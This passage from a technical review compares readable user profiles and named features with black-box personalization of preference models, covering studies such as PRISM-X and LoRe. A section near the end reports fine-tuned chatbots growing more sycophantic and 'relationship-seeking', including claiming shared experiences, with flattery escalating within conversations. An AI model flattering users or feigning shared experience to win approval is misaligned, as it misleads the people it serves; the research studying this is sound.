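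Fine-tuning on profiles had mixed results. With an eight-billion-parameter model, supplying the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With a three-billion-parameter model, it improved accuracy in only 5, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model became less accurate on all three subjects.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose from 72–76% to 98–99%. The judge can apply the right criteria once it has them, so the hard part is evidently working out what to write in the profile. But real profiles will rarely be this easy to apply, because Gemini wrote the response pairs around these criteria.

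### What an auditor can do with the text

Consider an invented profile for the user who wrote "I'm struggling with a loss":

> The user prefers short paragraphs to lists and wants practical suggestions before general reflections. They find comfort in religious faith when talking about grief, and they dislike being told to see a professional.

If the judge uses nothing else, this text shows what the system learned about the user. A reviewer whose rules forbid adapting to religion can see that the third sentence breaks them. The user can delete that sentence while keeping the preference for paragraphs, and can correct the last sentence if it came from one badly worded answer.

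When a user deletes a preference, the system must record the deletion. Otherwise, if the religious choices stay in the user's history, the next update may infer the same preference again. A system like P-GenRM writes a new analysis for every prompt, so it has no single profile to correct. The user's edit would have to become an instruction that every later analysis follows.

A reviewer can't check the system for all users before release by reading profiles, because each new user will have a different one. The developer could tell the summarizer never to mention religion and have another model search for violations, but a phrase such as "appreciates traditional sources of comfort" might get past both safeguards.

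### Whether the judge follows the profile

A readable profile doesn't show how the model uses it. A line in the profile may have no effect on the model's output, and a trait missing from the profile may still affect it.

Balepur and colleagues give examples of chatbots ignoring lines in a user's profile. A chatbot trained with ordinary direct preference optimization advised a user described as sober to hire a bartender, and gave ten ideas to someone who wanted a short list. Training on inferred personas helped, and eight people who wrote 144 personas of their own found the retrained chatbot's answers better tailored to them. But the test measured how well the chatbot writes answers, which is a different task from judging them.

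P-GenRM's two published analyses contain a mismatch. According to the analysis for the question about moral responsibility, the user cares more about values when the topic is ethical. Yet its criteria give values only five points, half as many as for the question about music. An auditor can spot this because the reasoning and the criteria are both in writing. It is harder to check whether the final scores follow from the criteria, because the system takes the scores from the model's generated text.

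Unstated traits are a particular problem when the judge's prompt also includes the user's past choices, as in both SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM. Someone could delete the sentence about faith from the invented profile, but if three choices of religious responses remain in the prompt, the judge may still favour such responses, and the profile would not show it.

A direct test would change one line of the profile, keep everything else fixed, and measure whether judgments change as the new line implies. The RPR dataset comes close to this test because its criteria are opposed, so a judge that follows the text must reverse its choice when the criterion changes. Shen and colleagues' model went against the criterion about one time in five, even when it was in the prompt. A full profile would probably be harder to follow, since its lines can conflict and many are irrelevant to the question.

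How well a model uses a profile also depends on its training. When Nam and colleagues trained only the summarizer and left the preference model unchanged, accuracy was between 42% and 54%, roughly chance. Larger general models could use the same kind of summary without further training. Adding summaries improved GPT-4o's predictions of PRISM users' choices by 19.5%, but GPT-4.1's by only 2.9%. Editing a profile may therefore affect some models' predictions much less than others'.

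### Checking profiles against known preferences

A profile can also be wrong about the user. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare these statements with the inferred personas. With their largest model, 56% of personas matched the statement of the user they described, but 46–47% matched that of a randomly chosen user, so much of what these personas contain must be true of almost anyone.

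Profiles can also get worse when a system revises them. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) shorten long profiles to fit particular tasks, such as writing an email or ranking products. One language model writes instructions for the revision, and another applies them to the profiles of example users. A third model does the task with the revised profiles. The first model then uses a written report on what went wrong to improve its instructions. After five rounds, the system keeps the instructions that worked best on a separate set of users. This is "verbal" reinforcement learning because the feedback changes only the instructions, not any model's weights.

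The revised profiles were less than a quarter as long as the originals, and performance improved by 3.8 points on average. To check the revised profiles, Liu and colleagues had a language model split each one into separate claims and compare them with the original. The original supported 97.5% of the claims and contradicted 0.2%.

The researchers also checked whether the profiles contained the preference that mattered for each test question, which was possible because the users were artificial and the benchmark recorded their preferences. The original profile contained the relevant preference in only 34.0% of cases. When it did, the revised profile kept it 83.3% of the time. Most of the loss therefore happened when a model first summarized the user's history.

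Users can delete a false line from their profile, but they are less likely to notice a missing preference. If the judge uses only the profile, a missing preference makes its predictions less accurate but has no hidden influence. A judge that also uses past choices can act on preferences that appear nowhere in the text the user approved.

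## How much accuracy named features give up, and why

A preference model that uses only named features can't use any information outside its list. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Movva and colleagues predicted the same held-out choices with three population models. The first is a regression on the 32 autoencoder features. The second is a regression on the 1,536-number embedding difference from which those features are computed. The third is a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter language model that reads the prompt and both responses.

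### The loss on five datasets

The table shows each model's AUC, along with the named features' gain over guessing as a share of the fine-tuned model's gain.

| Dataset | Named features | Dense embeddings | Fine-tuned model | Named features' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
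| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Named features keep two thirds of the gain on average, but the share ranges from less than a third to almost all of it, depending on the dataset. A developer with new data can't assume the average will hold.

A high share can also mean that the fine-tuned model did poorly. Named features predict choices better on Reddit than on LMArena, but their share is much lower on Reddit because the fine-tuned model does so well there. The Reddit data are probably easier to predict. The researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, whereas an LMArena choice is one visitor's vote.

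The fine-tuned model's accuracy is only an estimate of the best accuracy possible. A version with eight billion parameters had about the same accuracy on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), but a much stronger model might predict the same choices more accurately, which would lower every share in the table.

The researchers also removed questions with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Most choices on such questions may depend on correctness, and the researchers doubted that embeddings capture it. Across the full range of questions people ask a chatbot, named features would probably lose more accuracy than these figures show.

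### Where the accuracy goes

Subtracting one AUC from the next splits the loss into two parts:

| Dataset | Total loss | Lost from embeddings to features | Lost from fine-tuned model to embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Community Alignment | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
| HH | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PRISM | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Reddit | 0.116 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
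| Average | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0.063 |

The 32 features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing. Compressing the embeddings' 1,536 numbers into those features causes only about a third of the average loss, so a better autoencoder working on the same embeddings could probably recover little more than that third.

The other two thirds are lost before the autoencoder is involved. Some of this information may never have been in the embeddings, and some may be there in a form that the regression can't use. The regression only multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, while a fine-tuned network can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

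### What the features miss

Some preferences have no corresponding feature. The autoencoder is trained without data on what people chose, so it can miss a contrast that is rare but matters to them.

Movva and colleagues found direct evidence of such omissions when they compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads response pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. On five datasets, they put the top ten features from each method into one regression. Of the 50 principles from the earlier method, 21 still helped to predict choices alongside their autoencoder's top ten features. Some of the 21 might have stopped helping if the regression had included all 32 of the autoencoder's features.

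Longer feature lists did not improve the average AUC across the study's seven datasets, possibly because the extra features still come from the embeddings. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 did raise the number of distinct, reliably described ones from 24 to 72. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads the responses themselves to judge which one fits a principle better, so it can use information that the embeddings leave out.

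The researchers could reliably describe 31 of the 32 features on Community Alignment, but only 22 on LMArena, 23 on PRISM, 24 on HH and 25 on Reddit. They do not say whether the AUCs above also use the remaining features. If the AUCs do use them, some of the accuracy comes from features that nobody can name, and a model limited to named features would lose more accuracy.

A feature may also matter only for certain prompts. Jokes raise a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH. A single weight averages over such differences within a dataset. If a feature helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, its weight is zero and it has no effect on the model's predictions.

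To let the prompt matter, a model needs more than an extra term for the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term can't favour either of them. The prompt has to change how much a difference between the responses counts, which an interaction term does by multiplying the two:

score gap = Σ β_j d_j + Σ γ_jk p_k d_j

Here d_j is one number from the difference between the responses, p_k is one number from the prompt's embedding, and β and γ are weights that the regression learns. When Movva and colleagues added prompt–response interactions to the dense embeddings, AUC on HH rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the embeddings and the fine-tuned model. The average improvement across datasets was less than 0.01.

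The prompt likely matters on HH, because whether it is better to answer or hold back depends on the request. Responses that go along with violent or illegal requests lose 14 percentage points on this dataset, and so do responses that deflect instead of answering. But the test used embeddings, so it doesn't show how much a readable model would gain from weights that change with the prompt.

The model in *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) has weights of this kind for 19 named attributes, including humor, politeness and respect for tradition, and the weights change with the text. It predicts which of two comments a Reddit community will vote up, and across 45 communities it was 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o. But PrefPalette had trained on Reddit votes while GPT-4o had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attributes' effect on accuracy. PrefPalette also combines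 the attributes with an ordinary, unreadable encoding of the text, and training gradually withdraws the attributes so that the finished model can work without them. The attribute weights therefore explain only part of each prediction.

Features that describe only the responses are also poorly suited to judging whether an answer is correct. One Community Alignment annotator preferred a comparison of two design programs because it made clear which devices one of them was for. The most active feature on that pair of responses described an impersonal, analytical style. A short list of general features would not include the fact that decided this choice.

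Readable features can do better on correctness if they come from a network that processes the question. In SARM, Zhang and colleagues place the features inside the preference model and train the layers beneath them on people's choices. The largest version scored 68.5 on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, against 69.7 for the best conventional model of its family, and 63.9 on mathematics, against 60.1. However, the researchers could describe only some of its roughly 65,000 features, of which 192 are active at a time. A reviewer could not read a list that long in a few minutes, as they could with Movva and colleagues' 32 features.

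Wang and colleagues' experts, whose weights also depend on the prompt, reduce accuracy by only one to three points, but the parts of the model beneath them remain opaque.

### A user with one unnamed preference

Suppose a hypothetical user follows two rules. In 60% of response pairs, one response uses paragraphs and the other a list, and the user picks the one with paragraphs. In the other 40%, both responses have the same format, and the user picks the one that explains things with an analogy. The model has a named feature for paragraphs but none for analogies.

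Named features can predict every choice about format but can only guess at the rest:

0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 50% = 80%

More data from this user won't raise that limit, but a related named feature might. If that feature points to the response with the analogy 70% of the time, the limit rises to 88%. A direct fit has no such limit, because with enough consistent choices it can learn both rules and approach 100% accuracy.

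Eldagla and colleagues came close to this with 60 artificial users who never contradicted themselves and supplied about 240 choices each, including those set aside for testing. A single scoring direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The experiment shows how well a direct fit can work on clean data, although it compared shared with individual preferences rather than named with unnamed features.

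With fewer choices, the order can reverse. A direct fit has to separate the user's two rules from all the other ways responses differ. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant contrasts, such as the number of exclamation marks, and each points to the chosen response half the time by chance. A simple method sets each contrast's weight by counting how often it pointed to the chosen response, subtracting how often it pointed to the rejected one, and dividing by the number of choices, n.

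Paragraphs then get a weight of about 0.6 and analogies about 0.4. Each irrelevant contrast gets a random weight of around 1/√n. On a new pair, the 100 random weights together produce noise with a standard deviation of √(100/n). The prediction is right if the real weight outweighs the noise, so the expected accuracy is

0.6 × Φ(0.6 / √(100/n)) + 0.4 × Φ(0.4 / √(100/n))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the user also picks the wrong response by mistake one time in five, the real weights shrink to 0.36 and 0.24, but the noise stays the same.

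| Choices from the user | Named features | Direct fit, no mistakes | Direct fit, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 59% | 56% |
| 70 | 80% | 67% | 60% |
| 300 | 80% | 81% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 94% | 83% |

These figures measure accuracy against what the user really prefers. Accuracy with named features stays at about 80% throughout because the model only has to learn which format the user likes, and a handful of choices is usually enough.

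The first two rows are close to the number of choices the median participants in PRISM and Community Alignment made, and with that little data, named features are much more accurate in this example. A real black-box method would need fewer choices than the simple one here to overtake them, because it can use other users' data to learn which contrasts tend to matter and can penalize large weights. Even so, a user with very few choices may not reach that point.

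The same effect appears in real data. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of the held-out ones. Their own version, which penalizes large weights, reached 72.5% in training and 67% on held-out choices. The pretrained preference model that both methods start from scored 64%, so LoRe's more flexible fit reduced held-out accuracy. With only one basis score, LoRe had little room to memorize and came within half a point of the pretrained model. Even with the penalized version, fitting new users with five choices per user lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

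### The same users, readable and black-box

The AUCs for named features, embeddings and fine-tuned models all come from population models, so they don't measure the gap between interpretable and black-box personalization.

A developer could even personalize named features without accepting the population loss, by adding a user's offsets to the score of a fine-tuned model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + Σ δ_j z_j)

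Here r is the fine-tuned model's score, z_j is the difference between the responses on feature j, and δ_j is the user's offset for that feature. The population part would still be a black box, but an auditor could read everything that differs between users. Readable personalization would then give up whatever accuracy a black-box per-user term could have added beyond the named offsets. Movva and colleagues did not test this combination, because their personalized model starts from a named-feature population model.

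To measure this loss of accuracy, researchers have to fit both kinds of personalization to the same users, which many datasets don't allow. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares inferred personas with five black-box methods on only one of its groups of tasks. In the other groups, every prompt belongs to a different user, and there are no recorded preferences to fit.

Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe with black-box methods on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using models of three sizes. The table shows accuracy in percent for SynthesizeMe's persona and examples and for the most accurate of those black-box methods at each size.

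| Model size | Arena, readable | Arena, black box | PRISM, readable | PRISM, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.8 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 58.3 |
| 8 billion | 61.6 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 58.2 |
| 70 billion | 62.0 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 55.7 |

Black-box methods are more accurate with the smallest model, but the readable method is more accurate with the largest. The 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena are about four to six points either way, so the gaps there are uncertain. On PRISM, where the intervals are less than two points, the black-box advantage at the two smaller sizes looks real. Group preference optimization was the only black-box method tested at the largest size, because the other two needed too much hardware.

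The reversal is probably due more to the judge than to readability. SynthesizeMe gives its text to a language model with no preference training, and larger models make better use of that text. The black-box methods train on people's choices and improve little with model size. The comparison therefore mixes the accuracy lost by making personalization readable with the difference between prompting and training.

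P-GenRM has the opposite problem, because its lead over the black-box methods depends on much heavier training. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training after the stage in which the model imitates written analyses, it scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM. The PRISM score was no better than those of the black-box methods, so the whole lead there came from reinforcement learning that those methods did not receive.

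These results show that a readable personalized model can outperform existing black-box ones, but not which kind would be more accurate with equal training. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would add named offsets and a black-box per-user term to the same population model, fit both to the same choices, and compare how much each improves accuracy for users whose data weren't used to choose the settings.

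## How much fitting the individual adds

Readable and black-box personalization both rest on the assumption that a per-user term improves predictions. If the improvement is small, a developer who avoids black-box parameters loses little accuracy. Two 2026 studies measured the improvement, one by predicting recorded choices and the other by asking people which chatbot they liked.

### Setting the personal part to zero

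In their version of LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a shared part, w̄, plus a personal deviation, δ_u:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Training penalizes large values of both, with a separate penalty strength for each. To see what the deviations contributed, the researchers set every δ_u to zero after training and predicted the same held-out choices again.

This test used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 response pairs each. The full model was three points more accurate than the pretrained preference model it was built on. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. The paper gives this difference the same sign for adding the deviations as for removing them, but the direction hardly matters when the difference is this small. The three-point gain therefore came from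 the population part, which learned the preferences these annotators share.

A penalty that was too strong could have produced the same result by keeping the deviations close to zero. The researchers therefore tried nine strengths, and even with no penalty the change was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

Another test simulated new users. The researchers trained the model on 140 annotators, froze everything except the deviations, and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60.

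| Pairs from the new user | Population part alone | With a fitted deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The declines at five and ten pairs are about as large as their spread across three runs, so it is safer to conclude that fitting these users did not help than that it did harm. The population part improved results for these users by 2.9 points over the pretrained model, even though it was trained without their choices.

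Annotators' shared preferences seem quite stable within the dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a population model to each. The first half's model predicted the second half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own model. But a population model fitted to PRISM was less accurate on Community Alignment than the pretrained model, at 59.8% against 63.6%. The shared preferences these models capture are preferences among the particular responses a dataset offers.

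Fitting individuals also added nothing on PRISM, where a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than one fitted to another user chosen at random. This is weaker evidence than the Community Alignment result because PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person.

### Preferences planted in the data

A method may find no individual preferences because it is bad at detecting them. To check for this, the researchers planted preferences in 60 artificial users and tried to recover them. A user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's.

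They also planted preferences in real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the space of response embeddings, either at random or to represent a quality such as confidence or fluency. They erased the annotators' existing preference along that direction, then changed the data so that one group of users liked responses further along it and another group disliked them. Each user had 15 pairs.

Accuracy was 54% with no planted preference and 83% with a planted preference half as large as the typical difference between two responses. Directions fitted to individual users were right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone. Fifteen pairs are evidently enough to detect a strong individual preference.

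Real preferences may be much weaker than the planted one. Making the planted preference eight times stronger did not improve accuracy further, so the method was already near its limit at the lower strength. The researchers report no results for weaker preferences, so it is unclear how weak a preference can be before the method misses it. The planted users also came in only two opposite types. In the more varied artificial population, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction.

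Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data. Weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent in some other way, could still exist. They took all the embeddings from one eight-billion-parameter preference model, which they did not retrain. That model had learned to score what people like in general, so it may have discarded some details on which people differ.

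### A held-out score that was too good

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted preferences more accurately than earlier methods and generalized better to new users. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list containing text. Converting the list to text put square brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response, so the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone.

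Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this error. It fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained preference model, when both responses were formatted the same way. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published figures.

The error also undid the personalization. LoRe's basis scores are supposed to differ from one another, but they all converged on the one direction that detected the brackets. In a separate error, the code loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead of the pretrained model's scoring layer, so the baseline was wrong too.

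Testing on held-out choices could not catch this error, because the held-out pairs also contained the brackets. A high held-out score therefore needs its own audit. This score was suspiciously high, since Dong and colleagues estimate that real people are probably no more than 90% consistent.

Randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses before preparing the data would have been a simple check. No model should then do better than 50%, but this one would have stayed near 98% because the code would have put brackets around whichever response was labeled "rejected".

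Named features would probably have exposed the problem too. A sparse autoencoder trained on these pairs should learn a feature for bracketed text, and that feature's weight would have been very large. This gives even a developer who cares only about accuracy some reason to fit a readable model alongside a black-box one.

### Asking the people themselves

Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether anyone would notice the difference in a conversation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years after they had rated responses for the original dataset, and 530 took part. Each participant compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

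- **Base model:** Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, as its developer released it.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model, trained further on the choices of all PRISM participants together.
- **Individual fine-tuning:** the same model and choices, trained with P-DPO's user embeddings. Each embedding mixed ten shared components, so only ten numbers differed from one user to the next.
- **Profile prompting:** an unmodified Llama model with information about the user in its prompt. Some participants got a version that knew only their demographics, and others got one that also had their stated preferences and a summary of their past choices.

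Participants held four conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversy, and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. They wrote an opening message, saw all four chatbots' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

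| | Individual fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Base model | Profile prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to base | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to base | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from pooled training. People rated the individually tuned chatbot only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. Rating is also the only one of the table's four measures on which the difference between the two chatbots is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Based on the full rankings, people would prefer the individually tuned chatbot in an estimated 51% of head-to-head comparisons (95% interval 49% to 53%). That is well below P-DPO's win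 rate in Li and colleagues' earlier test, where GPT-4o was the judge.

Even the 1.46 points may be too high. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled chatbot failed more often than the others. An error on the first turn cost a chatbot about 56 rating points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically, but Kirk and colleagues also tried other approaches, which gives several estimates of the gap:

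| Treatment of errors | Lead of individual over pooled fine-tuning, in rating points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 |
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Leave out conversations with errors | 0.9 |
| Leave out all four conversations if any had an error | 0.7 |
| Leave out participants who saw any error | 0.4 |

In the main analysis, a quarter of the individually tuned chatbot's lead over the base model comes from fitting the individual. With the strictest exclusions, that share drops to about 7%.

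Participants' tastes had probably not changed much since the training data were collected, as 92% agreed that the description of their preferences they had written two years earlier still fitted. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that pooled training already personalizes to some extent. People who ask similar questions often want similar answers, and a model can learn those patterns without knowing who is asking. If this is right, the gap is small because a model can infer much of what people want from their messages, not because everyone wants the same thing.

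The poor result for profile prompting is harder to interpret. Half the participants got an eight-billion-parameter version and half got a 70-billion-parameter version, and the larger version scored six points lower. If the two groups were equal in size, the smaller version scored about three points above the average for profile prompting, which is within a point of the base model, so the profile itself may have done little harm. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they did not optimize the prompts and that profiles probably work better with more capable models.

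Participants were also poor at recognizing personalization. When asked which opening answer felt most personalized, they tended to pick the one they liked best. They rarely picked the chatbot that had a description of them in its prompt, and they did not reliably distinguish individual from pooled fine-tuning. Users therefore can't rely on how a system's answers feel to tell whether it has adapted to them.

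### Longer, friendlier and more flattering

Fine-tuning changed the answers in ways that had little to do with any one person. Opening answers from both fine-tuned chatbots averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for profile prompting. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57.

The individually tuned chatbot still did better than the base model after an adjustment for length, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that fitting individuals does more than lengthen answers. But the pooled chatbot is the fairer comparison, because it had the same training without the user embeddings. With the adjustment, the rating gap between the two fine-tuned chatbots falls to 0.7 points, and their odds of ranking first are identical. The adjustment also removes profile prompting's disadvantage in the rankings and nearly halves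 it in the ratings. It is imperfect for full conversations, though, since people may talk longer with a chatbot they already like.

GPT-5.4 scored each conversation on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned chatbots scored higher than the other two on specificity, sycophancy and "relationship-seeking", which means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that showed more of each of these traits. The last column is the product of the first two.

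| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit of the trait, at equal length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

On this rough calculation, nearly half of the rating gain associated with the three traits comes from flattery and friendliness, and the rest from more specific answers. The ratings are only correlated with the traits, so the split could be wrong. The sycophancy also escalated within conversations. A more flattering message from either the chatbot or the user tended to precede a more flattering reply from the other.

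Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits may harm them over months of use. The experiment did not measure long-term effects. Making the per-user term readable would not solve this problem, because the pooled chatbot has no per-user term and was trained on the same kind of approval. An auditor would also have to examine the population model.

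### Simulated participants

Much of the evidence for black-box personalization comes from simulated users or language models acting as judges. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, based on the person's demographics and self-described values and preferences.

As a group, the simulated participants who held their own conversations ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants did. Predictions for individuals were much less reliable. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first-place rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the pooled chatbot above the individually tuned one, the opposite of the real participants' order.

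When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its accuracy fell to 32%. It ranked the chatbot in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time, although the order was random. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while those simulated by GPT-4o favoured long-running debates such as universal basic income.

Errors of this size matter a great deal when testing whether individual fine-tuning is slightly better than pooled fine-tuning, and less when one chatbot is much better than another. GPT-4o is an old model and was given a simple prompt, so newer simulators may do better. They would need to pass the same comparison with real people before anyone relied on them.

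### What participants would accept

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six sources of information that an AI could use for personalization. Each score below is the average of three ratings: how useful the source would be, how comfortable participants would feel, and how much control they would keep.

| Source of information | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Preferences the user writes down | 76 |
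| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People preferred systems that ask them what they want. The two sources that require deliberate input averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for the four that a system could use without asking.

The survey doesn't settle the choice between readable and black-box personalization, because it asked only where the information comes from and not whether users can read what the system learns from it. People accept the use of their ratings, but they can't inspect an embedding trained on them. A profile that a model infers from someone's chat history is readable, but chat history is a less welcome source. A profile that users write themselves is readable and comes from a source they accept, although people can't describe everything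 they like.

### Why one weight helped and eight did not

Movva and colleagues raised AUC on Community Alignment by up to 1.1% by giving each user a single weight on paragraphs versus lists, but Eldagla and colleagues gave each user eight weights on the same dataset and found no gain. The two studies differ in several ways, and nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the explanations below are conjecture, though some arithmetic helps compare them.

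One possible cause is the number of weights. Every fitted weight contains some noise, which makes predictions worse. By a standard approximation, fitting k weights without a prior to n pairs raises the average penalty on a new pair (the negative logarithm used in training) by

k / (2n)

Knowing a user's exact weight on paragraphs would lower the same penalty. If most predictions are near even odds, the average saving is about

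½ × 0.25 × τ² = ½ × 0.25 × 0.42² = 0.022

where τ is the spread of that weight between people. One weight then pays for itself after about 23 pairs. If eight weights are fitted and only one of them matters, the break-even point is about 180 pairs. The median annotator in Eldagla and colleagues' main test had about 135 pairs for training, after the researchers set aside 40% for validation and testing.

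They also tried a version with one weight per user, but it was not comparable to a weight on paragraphs. With a single shared direction, the personal weight strengthens or weakens all of a user's preferences together, so it can't change which of two responses scores higher unless it becomes negative, which happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits.

A prior or penalty reduces the noise, but the two studies applied it differently. Movva and colleagues allowed a large offset on paragraphs, where people differ widely, and no offset on any other feature. Eldagla and colleagues penalized deviations equally in every direction. Such a penalty would also suppress a real preference for paragraphs if it were strong enough to suppress the noise, and a weaker one would leave the noise in. This could explain why none of the nine penalty strengths they tried helped.

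The choice of metric probably explains less. AUC can register improvements that accuracy misses, but if scores roughly follow bell curves, a gain of about 0.01 in AUC at this level corresponds to 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. That is at least three times the spread between Eldagla and colleagues' runs, so they should have detected it.

The difference between the population models may matter more. Movva and colleagues' model doesn't see the prompt, so a personal weight on lists may partly reflect what a person asks about. Eldagla and colleagues' embeddings include the prompt, so their population part could already have learned that lists suit some requests, such as travel itineraries. A personal weight would then add less. Kirk and colleagues give a similar explanation for why pooled fine-tuning did so well.

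The samples are unlikely to explain the different results. Both studies used English text and tested people who had made many choices. Movva and colleagues fitted their population model to a separate group of annotators, whereas Eldagla and colleagues' main test used the same annotators for both parts of the model. But Eldagla and colleagues also tested 60 new annotators who had no influence on the population part, and fitting them individually didn't help either.

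An experiment could separate the two most likely explanations by adding one personal weight on paragraphs to Eldagla and colleagues' population model and fitting it to the same 200 annotators. If the gain disappeared, the weight had probably been a proxy for the prompt. If the gain remained, the eight-weight model had probably failed to detect a real preference because of noise, and choosing a few features in advance would both improve accuracy and limit what a system can learn about its users.

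## Whether readable descriptions match what the model does

Limiting personalization to a few permitted features protects users only if each feature measures what its name describes. Suppose a developer lets the weight on "uses paragraphs instead of lists" vary by user, but the feature also responds to religious content. A reviewer would approve the feature as harmless formatting, and the system would still adapt to users' religion.

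Even when the name is right, the feature may not be the reason people chose as they did.

### Measuring fidelity

Movva and colleagues check each phrase with a measure called fidelity. A language model marks each of 300 response pairs +1 if the phrase fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values.

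Suppose a feature has the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 on four pairs. If the judge marks them 1, 0, 0 and −1, fidelity is 0.89. Changing the last mark to 1 lowers fidelity to zero. Even a perfect phrase would score below 1, because the marks record only the direction of a difference, while the feature's values also record its size. If the values follow a bell curve, fidelity would be about 0.80 for a judge who always got the direction right.

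To see whether the autoencoder was worth the trouble, the researchers also named features from two simpler sources. One was the 32 numbers in the embedding that vary most. The other was the first 32 principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. These are averages over seven datasets:

| Source of the features | Mean fidelity | Reliably described, out of 32 | Reliably described and distinct |
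|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Most variable embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

(The paper's full feature lists average about 23 reliable descriptions per dataset, so this comparison probably comes from separate runs.)

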